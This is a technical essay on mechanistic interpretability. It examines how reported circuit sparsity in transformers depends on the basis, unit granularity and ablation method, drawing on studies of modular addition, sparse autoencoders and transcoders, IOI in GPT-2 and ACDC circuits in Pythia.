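The best-known case in which neurons give a less compact description than another basis is modular addition, where sums wrap around like the hours on a clock. With a modulus of 113, 100 + 20 = 7. Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons on this task and worked out how it computes the answer (*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, 2023).

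The network first places each number a on several circles by computing cos(wₖa) and sin(wₖa), where wₖ = 2πk/113 and k is the frequency, the number of times the circle goes round as a runs from 0 to 112. The attention and MLP layers then combine the two inputs using the identity

cos(wₖ(a + b)) = cos(wₖa) cos(wₖb) − sin(wₖa) sin(wₖb)

and the matching one for the sine. The last step gives each possible answer c a logit made up of terms of the form cos(wₖ(a + b − c)). Every term reaches its peak at the correct answer. At other answers the waves have different heights and tend to cancel.

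The network relied on five of the 56 possible frequencies. Its output depended almost entirely on ten directions in the space of neuron activations, a sine and a cosine for each frequency. When Nanda and colleagues removed everything except these directions, the loss fell from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 1.2 × 10⁻⁷. When they removed only these directions, the loss rose to 5.27, higher than the 4.73 expected from guessing uniformly among the 113 answers.

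The same computation involves most of the layer in the neuron basis. A single frequency explained more than 85% of each neuron's variance for 433 of the 512 neurons, and 44 neurons shared frequency 14. Most neurons are therefore organised by frequency, but an analyst counting them would find hundreds of units, compared with ten in the Fourier basis.

The network still needs neurons, even though the ten directions describe what the MLP passes on to the output. The identity above requires multiplying functions of a and b, which no linear map can do, so the nonlinear parts of the network have to compute the products. The ablations keep or remove directions rather than neurons, so they don't show how few neurons would be enough.

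Later studies found that networks can solve the task in other ways using the same Fourier basis, so finding the basis was not enough to identify the algorithm. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained a transformer with fixed attention weights on addition modulo 59. It also placed the numbers on circles, but it averaged the positions of the two inputs instead of adding their angles. Averaging gives each circle's logits an extra factor, |cos(wₖ(a − b)/2)|, which is close to zero when the two numbers are nearly opposite each other. A formula with this factor explained 99% of the variance in the logits from a single circle, against about 75% for the formula without it. One circle gave 32.8% accuracy and three gave 91.4%, because the circles fail on different pairs.

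The number of frequencies a network uses also depends on its architecture. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) notes that the transformers of Nanda and colleagues used three to eight frequencies, whereas one-layer MLPs in other work used all of them. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analyses a network of the second kind, with 512 neurons and a modulus of 23. Each neuron responded to one frequency, and together the neurons covered all 11. A single neuron gives a noisy answer, but the neurons for each frequency have evenly spaced phases, so their errors largely cancel when the network sums their outputs.

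That network is dense if one counts frequencies, since it uses all 11, but sparse if one counts links between neurons and frequencies, since it has 512 of a possible 5,632. The Fourier basis simplifies the description of both networks, but only the transformer can then be described with a small share of the available units.

An analyst also has to know that the Fourier basis is worth trying. As *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) points out, Fourier transforms are specific to modular addition. Nanda and colleagues had a strong clue because they saw periodic patterns in the network's activations, but most language model behaviours offer nothing as clear.

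### Comparing circuit sizes across bases

Before calling a computation dense, a researcher should measure the smallest circuit they can find in several bases:

- the MLP activations, which the nonlinearity privileges
- the MLP outputs or the residual stream, to see how much the choice matters
- directions computed from the weights or activations, such as singular vectors, which would have exposed the averaging layer
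- any basis that the structure of the task suggests, such as frequencies for a task that wraps around
- a learned dictionary, if one exists for the model

A comparison of bases should use the same inputs, ablation, measure and tolerance for each. The bases contain different numbers of units, so the researcher should report both the number of units in each circuit and their share of the units in that basis. The comparison is also worth repeating with a second attribution method, since switching from IG to RelP was enough to remove the difference between neurons and SAE features.

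If the circuit is 100 times smaller in one admissible basis than in another, the larger size reflects the choice of coordinates and is not evidence that the computation is dense in general. A twofold difference is harder to interpret because the search may work better in one basis. If the circuit is large in every basis on the list, this supports the claim that the computation is dense, but the list may omit a basis in which the circuit is small. For example, someone who studied modular addition without considering a Fourier basis could find only large circuits.

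## Learned decompositions and the density they can hide

When a task has no obvious patterns to suggest a basis, as the periodic patterns in modular addition do, researchers can find one by training a sparse autoencoder (SAE) or a transcoder. Circuits made of the learned features are often small. But the training rewards having few active features, so it can make even a dense computation look sparse.

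### Superposition and interference

The case for learned features rests on superposition, the idea that a network can represent more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap. For example, three features can share two dimensions if their directions are 120° apart. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, study small networks of this kind:

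h = Wx

output = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Here x lists the features' values, W packs them into the smaller space, and Wᵀ reads them out again. Suppose the network only has to copy its features, which takes three connections. The connections it actually has between features are the entries of WᵀW:

```
          1   −1/2  −1/2
WᵀW =   −1/2    1   −1/2
        −1/2  −1/2    1
```

An analyst would count nine connections, although six are side effects of the packing. If only the first feature is active and b is zero, the readings are (1, −1/2, −1/2), and ReLU turns them into (1, 0, 0), an exact copy of the input. If the first two features are both active, each comes out at half strength. The network loses little as long as the features rarely occur together.

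Olah and colleagues call the six extra entries interference weights. They define an interference weight either as the difference between the observed weight and the one an ideal, uncompressed network would have, or as a weight that can be removed without increasing the loss. These definitions don't always agree. In a toy network with 100 features in 20 dimensions, two training runs matched in their real weights but not in their interference weights. In a more complicated toy network, real and interference weights overlapped in size, so an analyst couldn't separate them by dropping the small ones.

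If language models store features this way, neurons are the wrong units, because a feature spread over ten neurons looks like ten units, and much of the apparent density is interference. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) report in *Circuit Tracing* that transcoders clearly beat neurons on all their measures, which supports using learned features. However, their neuron baseline sets every weak activation to zero without correction, and Shabalin and Piotrowski found that a trained linear correction helps neurons a great deal.

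### How SAEs and transcoders work

An SAE reads a layer's activations x, converts them into feature activations f, and tries to rebuild x from them:

f = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

Each feature has an encoder vector, a row of W_enc, which determines when the feature is active. It also has a decoder vector dᵢ, a column of W_dec, which is what the feature adds to the reconstruction. A common training loss is

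‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ‖dᵢ‖

The first term is the reconstruction error and the second is a penalty on active features. Multiplying by the length of dᵢ ensures that shrinking an activation and lengthening its decoder vector to compensate doesn't reduce the penalty. A larger λ gives fewer active features and a larger error. The researcher chooses λ, so the number of active features partly reflects that choice.

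A transcoder has the same form as an SAE but reads the input of an MLP and predicts its output. It therefore replaces the neurons in a circuit, whereas an SAE describes activations that the neurons still compute. This also makes connections easier to calculate. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) separates each circuit into a part that depends on the input and a part that doesn't. Along a direct path through the residual stream, one feature's effect on a later feature is its activation times a fixed virtual weight, which is the dot product of the first feature's decoder vector and the later feature's encoder vector. In models with 120 million to 1.4 billion parameters, transcoders were at least as sparse, faithful and interpretable as SAEs.

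Ameisen and colleagues use cross-layer transcoders (CLTs), in which a feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. The predicted output of layer ℓ is therefore a sum over all layers up to ℓ:

ŷ^ℓ = Σ_{ℓ′≤ℓ} W_dec^{ℓ′→ℓ} a^{ℓ′}

Here a^{ℓ′} is the vector of feature activations at layer ℓ′. The penalty is λ Σᵢ tanh(c‖dᵢ‖aᵢ), where c is a constant. Because tanh levels off, this penalty tracks the number of active features more closely than a sum of their activations would.

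None of these losses penalises the number of neurons used to compute a feature, the size of the dictionary, or the number of connections between features, and all of them allow some reconstruction error. A dense computation can go unnoticed in any of these four ways.

### What attribution graphs leave to error nodes

Ameisen and colleagues trained CLTs on an 18-layer research model and on Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku. The largest CLT for the research model had 10 million features, with 88 active per token on average and a normalised reconstruction error of about 11.5%. The largest for Haiku had 30 million features, with 235 active and an error of 21.7%.

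Errors accumulate when the CLT replaces every MLP. For the 18-layer model, the replacement's most likely token matched the original's on only 50% of test prompts. The test was harder than ordinary text because it used only tokens that the original model predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence.

To study a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a local replacement model. They calculate the difference between each MLP's true output and the CLT's prediction, then add it back as a constant. As in RelP, they also hold the attention weights and normalisation divisors fixed. The local model matches the original's output exactly, however poor the CLT is, so the match is not evidence that the features alone are enough.

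The local model's attribution graph shows how token vectors and features contribute to each other and to the output. The added constants appear as error nodes, which have outgoing edges but no incoming ones. *What is the functional role of SAE errors* calls error nodes a key limitation of the method. An error node counts as one node, but the computation behind it could involve a few neurons or most of the layer.

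Two scores measure how much of the graph's influence the error nodes account for. Both use absolute edge weights, rescaled so that each node's incoming edges add up to 1. Suppose the output gets 0.8 of its input from a feature and 0.2 from an error node, and the feature gets 0.75 of its input from a token and 0.25 from another error node. The replacement score is the share of the output's influence that can be traced back to the token, which is 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.60. The completeness score averages the share of each node's input that doesn't come from error nodes, with more weight on influential nodes, so here it lies between 0.75 and 0.80.

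Ameisen and colleagues report a replacement score of 0.61 and a completeness score of 0.80 for the 10-million-feature CLT, compared with 0.37 and 0.78 when each layer has a separate transcoder. These scores appear beside two graphs for an example prompt and may describe only those graphs. By the replacement score, which is the stricter of the two, nearly 40% of the influence in the CLT graph begins at error nodes.

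The replacement scores differ much more than the completeness scores, probably because errors multiply along a path. Two steps that each explain 80% of their input together explain 64%, while four steps at 78% explain only 37%. CLT paths tend to be shorter. On another example prompt, their average length was 2.3, compared with 3.7 for separate transcoders.

Removing nodes to make the graph readable leaves more of the computation unexplained. The table below shows the effect for a prompt that asks the model to complete an acronym. The removed nodes count as errors.

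| Nodes kept | Completeness score |
|---|---|
| 236 | 0.87 |
| 137 | 0.83 |
| 55 | 0.70 |
| 27 | 0.58 |

Here too, the circuit's size depends on the tolerance. The score depends on the inputs. For example, when Ameisen and colleagues traced how Haiku refused a malware request written in scrambled capitals, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes.

The graphs also omit the computation that sets the attention weights. For example, if a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later reaches "Aunt" again, the graph for Haiku shows that the earlier "Sally" promotes "Sally" as the next word, but not why the model attended to the earlier one. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to explain attention weights through interactions between features.

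### The neurons behind a feature and the size of the dictionary

A circuit of five dictionary features can involve 5,000 neurons if each feature depends on a different thousand. Researchers who accept superposition will attribute the 5,000 to how the network stores features, because they expect the neurons' other effects to be interference. Finding a small feature circuit doesn't establish this. They would also have to show that those other effects don't contribute to the behaviour.

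A dictionary can also be far larger than the model it describes. Ameisen and colleagues estimate the resources needed to train a CLT with 2 million features for Gemma 2 2B, which has 26 layers and a residual stream 2,304 numbers wide. Each feature needs one encoder vector and, on average, about 13 decoder vectors, so the CLT would have about 65 billion parameters (2 million × 2,304 × 14), roughly 25 times as many as the model.

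Larger dictionaries also tend to divide general features into specific ones. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a feature active on all of them. They found none, and the features became more specific as the CLT grew. Each prompt could then have its own small circuit even if the twelve together need many features.

### Connections between features

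In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) tested how much of a network's apparent density is interference. They trained a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters, replaced its MLP with a transcoder of 4,096 features, and calculated the virtual weights between tokens, positions, features and logits. This produced about 331 million virtual weights, because every pair of items has its own weight instead of sharing the residual stream.

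Some of these weights were clearly interference. The largest direct connection from the token "IN" promotes "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. If most of the 331 million weights were interference, deleting them would reveal a sparse network.

Turner and colleagues deleted weights in order of their estimated effect on the output probabilities, smallest first. The loss was about 3.3 nats at the end of training. Deleting 70% of the weights raised it by about 0.01 nats, and deleting 85% raised it by 0.07. The remaining 15% still came to about 50 million weights, 17 times the original parameter count. When they kept only 1%, close to the original count, the model performed much worse.

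They also estimated how individual weights affect the loss. For 47.6% of a random sample of 7,765 weights, removing the weight made the loss worse on average. But an estimated 2.4% of the weights provide 90% of the total benefit, and 13.6% provide 99%. Even that 2.4% is about 8 million weights, nearly three times the model's parameter count.

Turner and colleagues conclude that the model is still dense in this basis. Interference explains much of the apparent density, but tens of millions of useful connections remain. They suspect that another basis would be sparser, perhaps one that groups tokens by language or part of speech, but they haven't found one. Their count covers everything the model does, so a single behaviour might still use few of these connections. Some newer methods, such as Jacobian SAEs, also train for sparse connections.

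### A transcoder that computes something else

Even a transcoder with no error on its training data may compute its outputs differently from the MLP it replaces. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, demonstrates this with a network that takes the absolute value of each input:

yᵢ = ReLU(xᵢ) + ReLU(−xᵢ)

A transcoder trained on random inputs, most of them zero, learns essentially this solution. Olah then made 5% of the training inputs the same point, p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, ...). The original network has to use three neurons on p, one for each nonzero input. The transcoder learned a new feature that responds to p as a whole:

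p × ReLU(λ p·x − b)

In this formula, λ is a scaling factor, unrelated to the sparsity penalty. With λ = 2 and b = 5, for instance, the feature's activation on p is 2 × 3 − 5 = 1, so it correctly outputs (1, 1, 1, 0, ...). On (1, 0, 0, ...), the sum inside the ReLU is −3, so the feature is inactive.

The transcoder also changed the ordinary features for the first three inputs so that they no longer respond to p. Suppose the first became ReLU(x₁ − 0.6x₂ − 0.6x₃). It would still give 1 on (1, 0, 0) and would now give 0 on p. But it would give 0.4 on (1, 1, 0), and if the second feature changed in the same way, the transcoder would output (0.4, 0.4, 0) instead of (1, 1, 0). Such inputs are rare in the training data, so this error adds little to the training loss.

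The number of active features on p has fallen from three to one, although the original network does not treat p specially. But the connections have become denser. In the original network, a small change to each input near p affects only the corresponding output, so three input-output pairs are linked. The new feature sums all three inputs and writes to all three outputs, linking nine pairs.

Because of this difference, Olah tried penalising the transcoder when its Jacobian, the table of how much each output changes with each input, differed from the network's. The penalty almost completely removed the new feature. He presents the result as preliminary and expects that superposition would make an exact match between the Jacobians undesirable in real models.

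Cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) can diverge more from the model's computation because a feature can affect later layers without passing through the steps in between. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", separate transcoders for each layer gave a seven-step path of Copenhagen features only. The CLT merged them into features in layer 1. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that the model may really use those steps, in which case the CLT's circuit is too small. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows the same problem in a toy model whose true circuits are known. The CLT replaced multi-step circuits with sums of one-step circuits that produced the same behaviour.

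Ameisen and colleagues checked their graphs by comparing the effects of changing activations in the original model and in the local replacement. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew considerably over further layers. These tests support individual steps in a graph better than a count of all the steps between prompt and answer.

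### Sparse Weight Decomposition

Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, make the connections sparse instead of the activations. They approximate a weight matrix W by the product of two matrices, A and B, that consist largely of zeros:

W ≈ AB

Each column of A and the matching row of B form one unit. The unit reads the inputs where its column is nonzero and writes to the outputs where its row is nonzero. The fitting procedure minimises the average of ‖hW − hAB‖² over sample inputs h, with a limit on the number of nonzero entries. In GPT-2 small, the second MLP matrix of a layer has 3,072 × 768 = 2.36 million entries. In the main comparison, A and B together have half as many nonzero entries.

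To find a circuit, Yan and colleagues rank the units by attribution and mean-ablate those outside the top k. They first replaced only the second MLP matrix in layer 8 of GPT-2 and tested four tasks, including indirect object identification. Their units needed far fewer edges than a transcoder with nearly the same language-modelling loss to reach the same levels of sufficiency and necessity. Fitting the units also took only a few thousand tokens, compared with about a million for the transcoder. The rest of GPT-2 was unchanged, so these edge counts cover a single matrix.

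Dividing the matrix into units doesn't by itself explain the saving. Yan and colleagues tested two factorisations that reproduce W exactly but have dense factors, and both needed more edges for the same performance. One was the singular value decomposition (SVD). The other used a random orthogonal matrix for B and calculated A to fit.

The way edges are counted guarantees part of this result. Each unit in the SVD connects to all 3,072 inputs and all 768 outputs, which makes 3,840 edges. Even with every unit kept, the SVD has 2.95 million edges and the sparse version only 1.18 million. The comparison shows that sparse factors reduce the edge count, but not that GPT-2 computes with these units. Yan and colleagues note that the units aren't unique and can change with the sample text, the starting values and the limit on nonzero entries.

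A stricter limit gave smaller circuits but a slightly worse replacement. When AB had a quarter as many nonzero entries as W, the difference between them was about 41% as large as W. A version fitted to the weights alone was closer to W, at about 37%, but preserved GPT-2's behaviour less well, so much of the 41% difference presumably lies in directions that real inputs seldom use.

Errors also accumulated when Yan and colleagues replaced all 48 attention and MLP matrices. The loss was 3.90, and retraining the nonzero values lowered it to 3.44. But they retrained those values to predict text rather than to match GPT-2's outputs, so a small circuit in the retrained model is weaker evidence about how GPT-2 works.

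### What to report beside circuit size

A study that finds a small circuit in a learned basis should report the error share on the same inputs as the circuit. For an attribution graph, this means reporting the replacement and completeness scores after removing nodes. For an SAE or transcoder circuit, the researcher can measure faithfulness with the error terms left in and again with them ablated. If a 50-feature circuit scores 0.9 with the error terms and 0.4 without them, the 50 features account for less than half of the behaviour by themselves.

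An analysis should report the dictionary's total number of features, the number active per token and the number of parameters, along with the number of connections the circuit uses.

The third quantity is the loss when the replacement runs in place of the original part, with no error terms added back. A small increase can be misleading if that part contributes little. Suppose a model's loss is 3.00, and it rises to 3.10 when a transcoder replaces one MLP, or to 3.20 when that MLP is mean-ablated instead. The transcoder raises the loss by only about 3%, but it preserves just half of the MLP's contribution.

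## Choosing the size of the units

After choosing a basis, an analyst has to decide how much of the network counts as one unit. A unit can be a layer, an attention head, a neuron or a single weight, and it can cover all token positions or only one. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) describes this decision as a standard step in circuit research, which researchers repeat with slightly different settings until they are satisfied with the explanation. The choice of unit can change the reported density about eightyfold for the same circuit.

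### One circuit, six densities

Every row of this table describes the circuit that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 small for indirect object identification (IOI).

| Unit | In the circuit | In the network | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention layer | 11 | 12 | 92% |
| Weight, including all MLPs | 61.7 million | 84.9 million | 73% |
| Head or MLP | 38 | 156 | 24% |
| Head | 26 | 144 | 18% |
| Edge | 1,041 | about 32,000 | 3% |
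| Head at one token position | 26 | 2,304 | 1.1% |

The 26 heads are spread over every layer except the second, which gives 11 of 12 layers.

Some rows include MLPs because Wang and colleagues left all 12 MLPs running. In early tests, GPT-2 small still did the task well when they knocked out any single MLP other than the first, but it failed when they knocked out all the MLPs after the first. The circuit therefore depends on MLPs that the usual count of 26 heads leaves out. Each MLP has 4.7 million weights (2 × 768 × 3,072) and each head has about 197,000 (4 × 768 × 64), so adding the MLPs raises the share of weights much more than the share of units.

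For the last row, Wang and colleagues assign each type of head to one position. For example, the heads that copy the name work at the final token, and those that detect a repeated name work at its second mention. The circuit therefore has 26 head-position pairs. Their figure of 1.1% fits a sentence of 16 tokens, which has 144 × 16 = 2,304 such pairs. If each word and punctuation mark is one token, their sentence templates have between 14 and 20 tokens before the missing name, so the circuit makes up 1.3% of the pairs in the shortest sentences and 0.9% in the longest.

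The edge count comes from Conmy and colleagues, who counted 1,041 edges in the hand-found circuit and about 32,000 in the whole model. An attention head has three inputs from the residual stream. The query and key determine where it attends, and the value determines what information it moves. Counting these inputs separately, and including the MLPs and the model's input and output, gives 32,491 edges. Treating them as one input gives 11,611. Dividing 1,041 by 11,611 would give 9%, but the 1,041 edges were counted with the three inputs separate.

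Even the 3% is approximate. Conmy and colleagues warn that circuits found by hand probably include unnecessary edges and miss important ones. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders also note in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (2024) that their software omits some kinds of edges that Conmy and colleagues' software counts.

Much of the drop from 24% of units to 3% of edges follows from how edges are counted. An edge can be in the circuit only if both its ends are, so a circuit with a fifth of the units has roughly a twenty-fifth of the edges even if it keeps every connection between them. If the 38 heads and MLPs had every possible connection to each other, the input and the output, there would be 1,770 edges, or 5% of the total. The circuit has more than half that many, so its parts are quite densely connected.

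### Coarse units and fine units

Suppose a layer has 1,000 neurons in ten blocks of 100, and a behaviour depends on ten of the neurons, or 1%. If all ten are in one block, an analyst who can only keep or remove whole blocks must keep 10% of the blocks. If there is one in each block, the analyst must keep every block and report that the layer is completely dense. A better search wouldn't help, because no smaller set of blocks is enough.

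Arora and colleagues found agreement circuits of only about 200 neurons. If each of the 32 MLPs in Llama 3.1 8B contains at least one of these neurons, an analysis that treats whole MLPs as units would have to include all 32. So if a behaviour needs most of a model's heads or MLPs, that is weak evidence that it needs most of what is inside them.

If all coarse units are the same size and the analyst keeps every one that contains a necessary part, the coarse share is at least as large as the fine share. A small share is therefore stronger evidence of sparsity when measured in heads than in neurons, and a large share is stronger evidence of density when measured in neurons. This rule can fail when the units differ in size, as with the MLPs in the table above.

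Fine units have the opposite problem. They can lower a circuit's share just by enlarging the total, as the inert units did earlier. Putting ten tokens of unrelated text before a 16-token IOI sentence would add 1,440 head-position pairs. The same 26 heads would fall from 1.1% of the pairs to 0.7%, even though they were doing the same work.

Pooling the positions avoids this, but a head that matters only at the final token then stays active at every token. The circuit therefore keeps more than necessary, which makes the test more lenient and the share higher.

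### Counting edges but testing units

A circuit can look much better than it is when a study counts its units in one way and tests them in another. Bayat Makou and colleagues measured this effect on a simple copying task. The model sees a sequence like "A B C D ... A B C" and must continue with "D". Each prompt has 21 tokens: five random words, a target word, ten distractors, and the first five words again.

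In four of the conditions, all the words in a prompt come from a single frequency band, based on how often they occur in the models' training data. In a fifth condition, the control, the words come from all four bands in proportion to their frequency. Bayat Makou and colleagues used five Pythia models and three independent samples of words for each condition, which gave 5 × 5 × 3 = 75 circuits.

They found the circuits with ACDC, a search algorithm from Conmy and colleagues. ACDC starts with all the edges between heads and MLPs and works backwards from the output. At each edge it substitutes the signal from a corrupted prompt, in which random words replace the repeated ones. If this barely changes the model's output probabilities, it removes the edge permanently.

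| Model | Edges in the model | Share in the circuit | Edges in the circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m | 1,324 | 30.9% | 410 |
| Pythia-160m | 11,467 | 12.3% | 1,410 |
| Pythia-410m | 80,581 | 4.4% | 3,550 |
| Pythia-1b | 10,009 | 9.1% | 910 |
| Pythia-1.4b | 80,581 | 2.8% | 2,260 |

The shares are averages over each model's circuits, and the last column is each share multiplied by the number of edges in the model. The number of edges in the circuit rises more than fivefold from the smallest model to the largest, although Bayat Makou and colleagues conclude from the shares that circuits are sparser in larger models. Pythia-1b has fewer layers and heads than Pythia-410m, so its circuit contains about twice the share of the model's edges but only a quarter as many edges. The pruning threshold also differs between models, so the circuits don't all meet the same tolerance.

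The study compares two ways of testing these circuits. Edge-level evaluation keeps only the selected edges. Source-level evaluation keeps every edge that leaves a unit if any of that unit's edges is in the circuit. In Pythia-1.4b, a first-layer head has 392 outgoing edges, so selecting one of them keeps all 392 in source-level evaluation.

Bayat Makou and colleagues measured the effect on a core of edges that appeared in all five conditions. Depending on the model, the core's accuracy was between 0.12 and 0.62 at the edge level and between 0.51 and 0.99 at the source level. The gap was 22 percentage points in the smallest model and 85 in the largest. It must be much smaller for the complete circuits in Pythia-1.4b, because their accuracy was already 0.88 at the edge level.

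A study that counts only the selected edges but tests whole source units reports the size of one circuit and the accuracy of a larger one. Testing whole units doesn't always give the higher score, though. Miller and colleagues found that the IOI circuit scored higher when they ablated edges than when they ablated units.

### Different circuits that do the same job

The circuits for different frequency bands looked specialised. In Pythia-1.4b, two circuits from different bands shared on average 37% of their combined edges, or about 54% of each circuit's own edges. In the four larger models, rarer words also had larger circuits.

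But repeated extractions from the same band differed almost as much. When Bayat Makou and colleagues drew new words from the same band and ran the search again, only 21–27% of the edges in Pythia-1.4b appeared in all three circuits, compared with 68–73% in Pythia-70m. Across the models, the circuits' accuracy on another sample's test prompts was still 99–102% of their accuracy on their own.

The core of edges found in all five conditions wasn't enough for the task. It achieved 71% of the full circuit's accuracy in the smallest model and only 14% in the largest. Adding the edges found in three or four conditions closed at least 99% of the gap in every model above 70M parameters.

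If the remaining differences reflected specialisation, the edges selected for rare words should help mainly with rare words. Bayat Makou and colleagues added each band's own edges to the strict core and found that accuracy on the other bands rose 81–97% as much as it did on that band. They describe the added edges as those found in a single condition. However, the gains they report on the band equal the whole gap between the core and the full circuit, and they also report that edges found in a single condition contribute almost nothing. They therefore probably added all of the circuit's edges outside the core, but the results still suggest that these edges are not specialised.

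Other tests supported the same conclusion. The researchers replaced the activations at the last position with those from a prompt in another band. In the four larger models, the output followed the other prompt at least 94% of the time, about as often as when both prompts came from the same band. A gradient-based search found largely different edges from ACDC, but its circuits also had no consistent advantage on their own band. A smaller replication on subject-verb agreement gave the same general result, except that circuits for rarer words weren't consistently larger. Bayat Makou and colleagues call the pattern phantom specialization.

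These tests might have missed real specialisation, so Bayat Makou and colleagues included a positive control. They trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules. One cue word required the model to copy an answer from the prompt, and another required it to use a memorised table instead. Seven models learned both rules. In six of these, ablation confirmed that copying depended on attention and that using the table depended on MLPs.

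The same procedure detected the difference in all six. Circuits for the same rule shared 79% of their combined edges and worked almost perfectly on each other's data. Circuits for different rules shared 21%, compared with 14% expected from their sizes alone. A circuit for one rule gave the right answer for the other 58% of the time, while guessing would give 50%.

Bayat Makou and colleagues acknowledge that this control is artificial and may not show whether the tests would detect competing mechanisms in a pretrained model. The main study covers one family of models, two tasks and one kind of variation in the inputs. It has only three samples per condition because the 75 extractions took about 736 GPU-hours, though the researchers recommend at least five for models with a billion parameters or more. The results for Pythia-70m need particular caution because it can't do the copying task reliably.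 The transfer test could miss advantages below about one to three percentage points.

The size of the units also limits the study. ACDC keeps or removes each edge at all positions together, so two bands could use the same edge at different positions and still appear to share a circuit. The study also does not test for specialised features inside a head or MLP.

Counting each head separately at each position would have caused a different problem. The normal and corrupted prompts differ only in their last five tokens, and earlier positions can't attend to later ones, so ablating a head at any of the first 16 positions replaces its value with an identical one. Those positions account for 76% of the head-position pairs, so no circuit would have needed more than the other 24%, regardless of how the network worked.

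### Circuits for one input and for many

Many inputs together may need far more units than any one of them, as noted earlier, and the total can grow quickly. Suppose each input needs 1% of the units, chosen independently at random. The share that n inputs need between them is

1 − 0.99ⁿ

This comes to 63% for 100 inputs and over 99% for 500. The result depends heavily on how much the circuits overlap. If nine tenths of each circuit is shared by all inputs and the rest varies at random, 100 inputs need about 10% of the units.

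Circuits for a whole task lie between these extremes. A search that averages over the task's inputs may drop a unit that matters for only a few of them. The task circuit can therefore be smaller than all the per-input circuits combined, but it will then fail on some inputs. Conmy and colleagues say that explaining a language model's behaviour across its whole training distribution is currently intractable, which is why researchers study individual tasks. Even if each task has a small circuit, the model as a whole may still need most of its parts.

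Combining circuits can also exaggerate how many edges a network needs. Two circuits from different bands in Pythia-1.4b together cover about 4.1% of the edges, compared with 2.8% for one. Either circuit works well on both bands, so most of this increase comes from the search picking different connections that do the same job. In the models trained on two rules, neither circuit can replace the other, so the network needs the edges of both. To tell these cases apart, a researcher has to test each circuit on the other's inputs before combining them.

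Counting only the edges common to all the circuits has the opposite fault, because in Pythia-1.4b this strict core keeps just 14% of the accuracy.

### Which ratios can be compared

Two studies' shares are directly comparable only if the studies use the same inputs, ablation, measure and tolerance. They must also use the same graph of the same model, treat token positions the same way, and test circuits at the level at which they count them. Pythia-410m and Pythia-1.4b have graphs of the same size, so their shares of 4.4% and 2.8% are reasonably comparable, apart from the difference in thresholds.

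If the graphs differ in size, the number of units indicates how much a person would have to examine, and the share indicates how much of the network the circuit leaves out. If the units include token positions, a study should also state the sentence length.

The ratio between the sizes of two circuits in the same graph is safer to compare across studies, because the size of the graph cancels out. For example, circuits for words in the lowest band were about 1.2 times as large as those for the highest band in Pythia-410m, and 1.3 times in Pythia-1.4b. These ratios don't show whether either circuit is sparse.

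The share of heads in a circuit can't be converted into a share of edges or neurons. A list of the circuit's edges shows which heads are in it, but a list of heads gives only the maximum number of edges. Conmy and colleagues had to use this maximum for two methods that select units, counting every edge between the units they kept. Those edge counts aren't comparable with ACDC's, because ACDC can remove an edge between two units and keep both. Publishing the full list of the finest units tested would let other researchers recount the circuit at any coarser level.

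## Choosing how to remove the rest of the network

A circuit test measures different things depending on what replaces the outputs of the units outside the circuit. In the table below, A(x) is a unit's output on the input x, and X′ is another input drawn at random from the same data.

| Ablation | Replacement for A(x) | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | Does the behaviour need the unit to output anything? |
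| Mean | the average of A(X′) | Does the behaviour need the unit's output to vary? |
| Resample | A(X′) | Does the behaviour survive if the output comes from an unrelated input? |
| Patching | A(x′), where x′ is a matched prompt | Does the behaviour need the information that differs between x and x′? |
| Optimal | the constant a* with the lowest loss | How well could the network do without information from the unit? |
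| Stochastic | r·A(x), with r random | Does the behaviour survive typical partial removals? |
| Adversarial | r·A(x), with r chosen to do the most damage | Does the behaviour survive every partial removal? |

In the last two rows, r lies between 0 and 1 and can differ from unit to unit. Terms vary between studies; for example, Miller and colleagues use "resample ablation" for patching as well.

### Units with constant outputs

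Suppose a network adds up the outputs of 100 units and subtracts 90. Ninety of the units always output 1. The other ten each output +1 or −1, depending on a different property of the input, so the result is the sum of those ten.

Under zero ablation, removing a constant unit lowers the result by 1 on every input, and removing a varying unit changes it by 1 in either direction. If the tolerance is below 1, the smallest circuit has all 100 units. Under mean ablation, the constant units keep their value of 1, so removing them changes nothing. The varying units have a mean of 0, so removing one still changes the result by 1, and the smallest circuit consists of the ten varying units.

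Both counts are valid: the network needs the 90 constant outputs, but they carry no information about the input. For IOI, Miller and colleagues suggest zero ablation if the circuit should include whatever makes the model expect a name, and mean ablation if the analyst takes that expectation as given.

The mean also depends on the data used to compute it. A unit that signals "a name comes next" is constant across IOI sentences but varies across ordinary text. If an analyst averages over ordinary text instead, the unit can become necessary.

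Zero ablation can give smaller circuits than mean ablation, as it usually did in a replication of Gao and colleagues' work on weight-sparse models.

A network can even have two correct circuits for the same task, depending on how the rest of the network is removed. Miller and colleagues showed this with Tracr, a tool that compiles a written program into the weights of a small transformer, so researchers know the algorithm in advance. One Tracr model outputs, at each position, the proportion of characters so far that are "x". The attention head in its second layer uses the edge from the input only to get each token's position. Positions are the same for every input, so patching the edge changes nothing and the circuit can exclude it. Zero ablation erases the positions, so the circuit must then include the edge.

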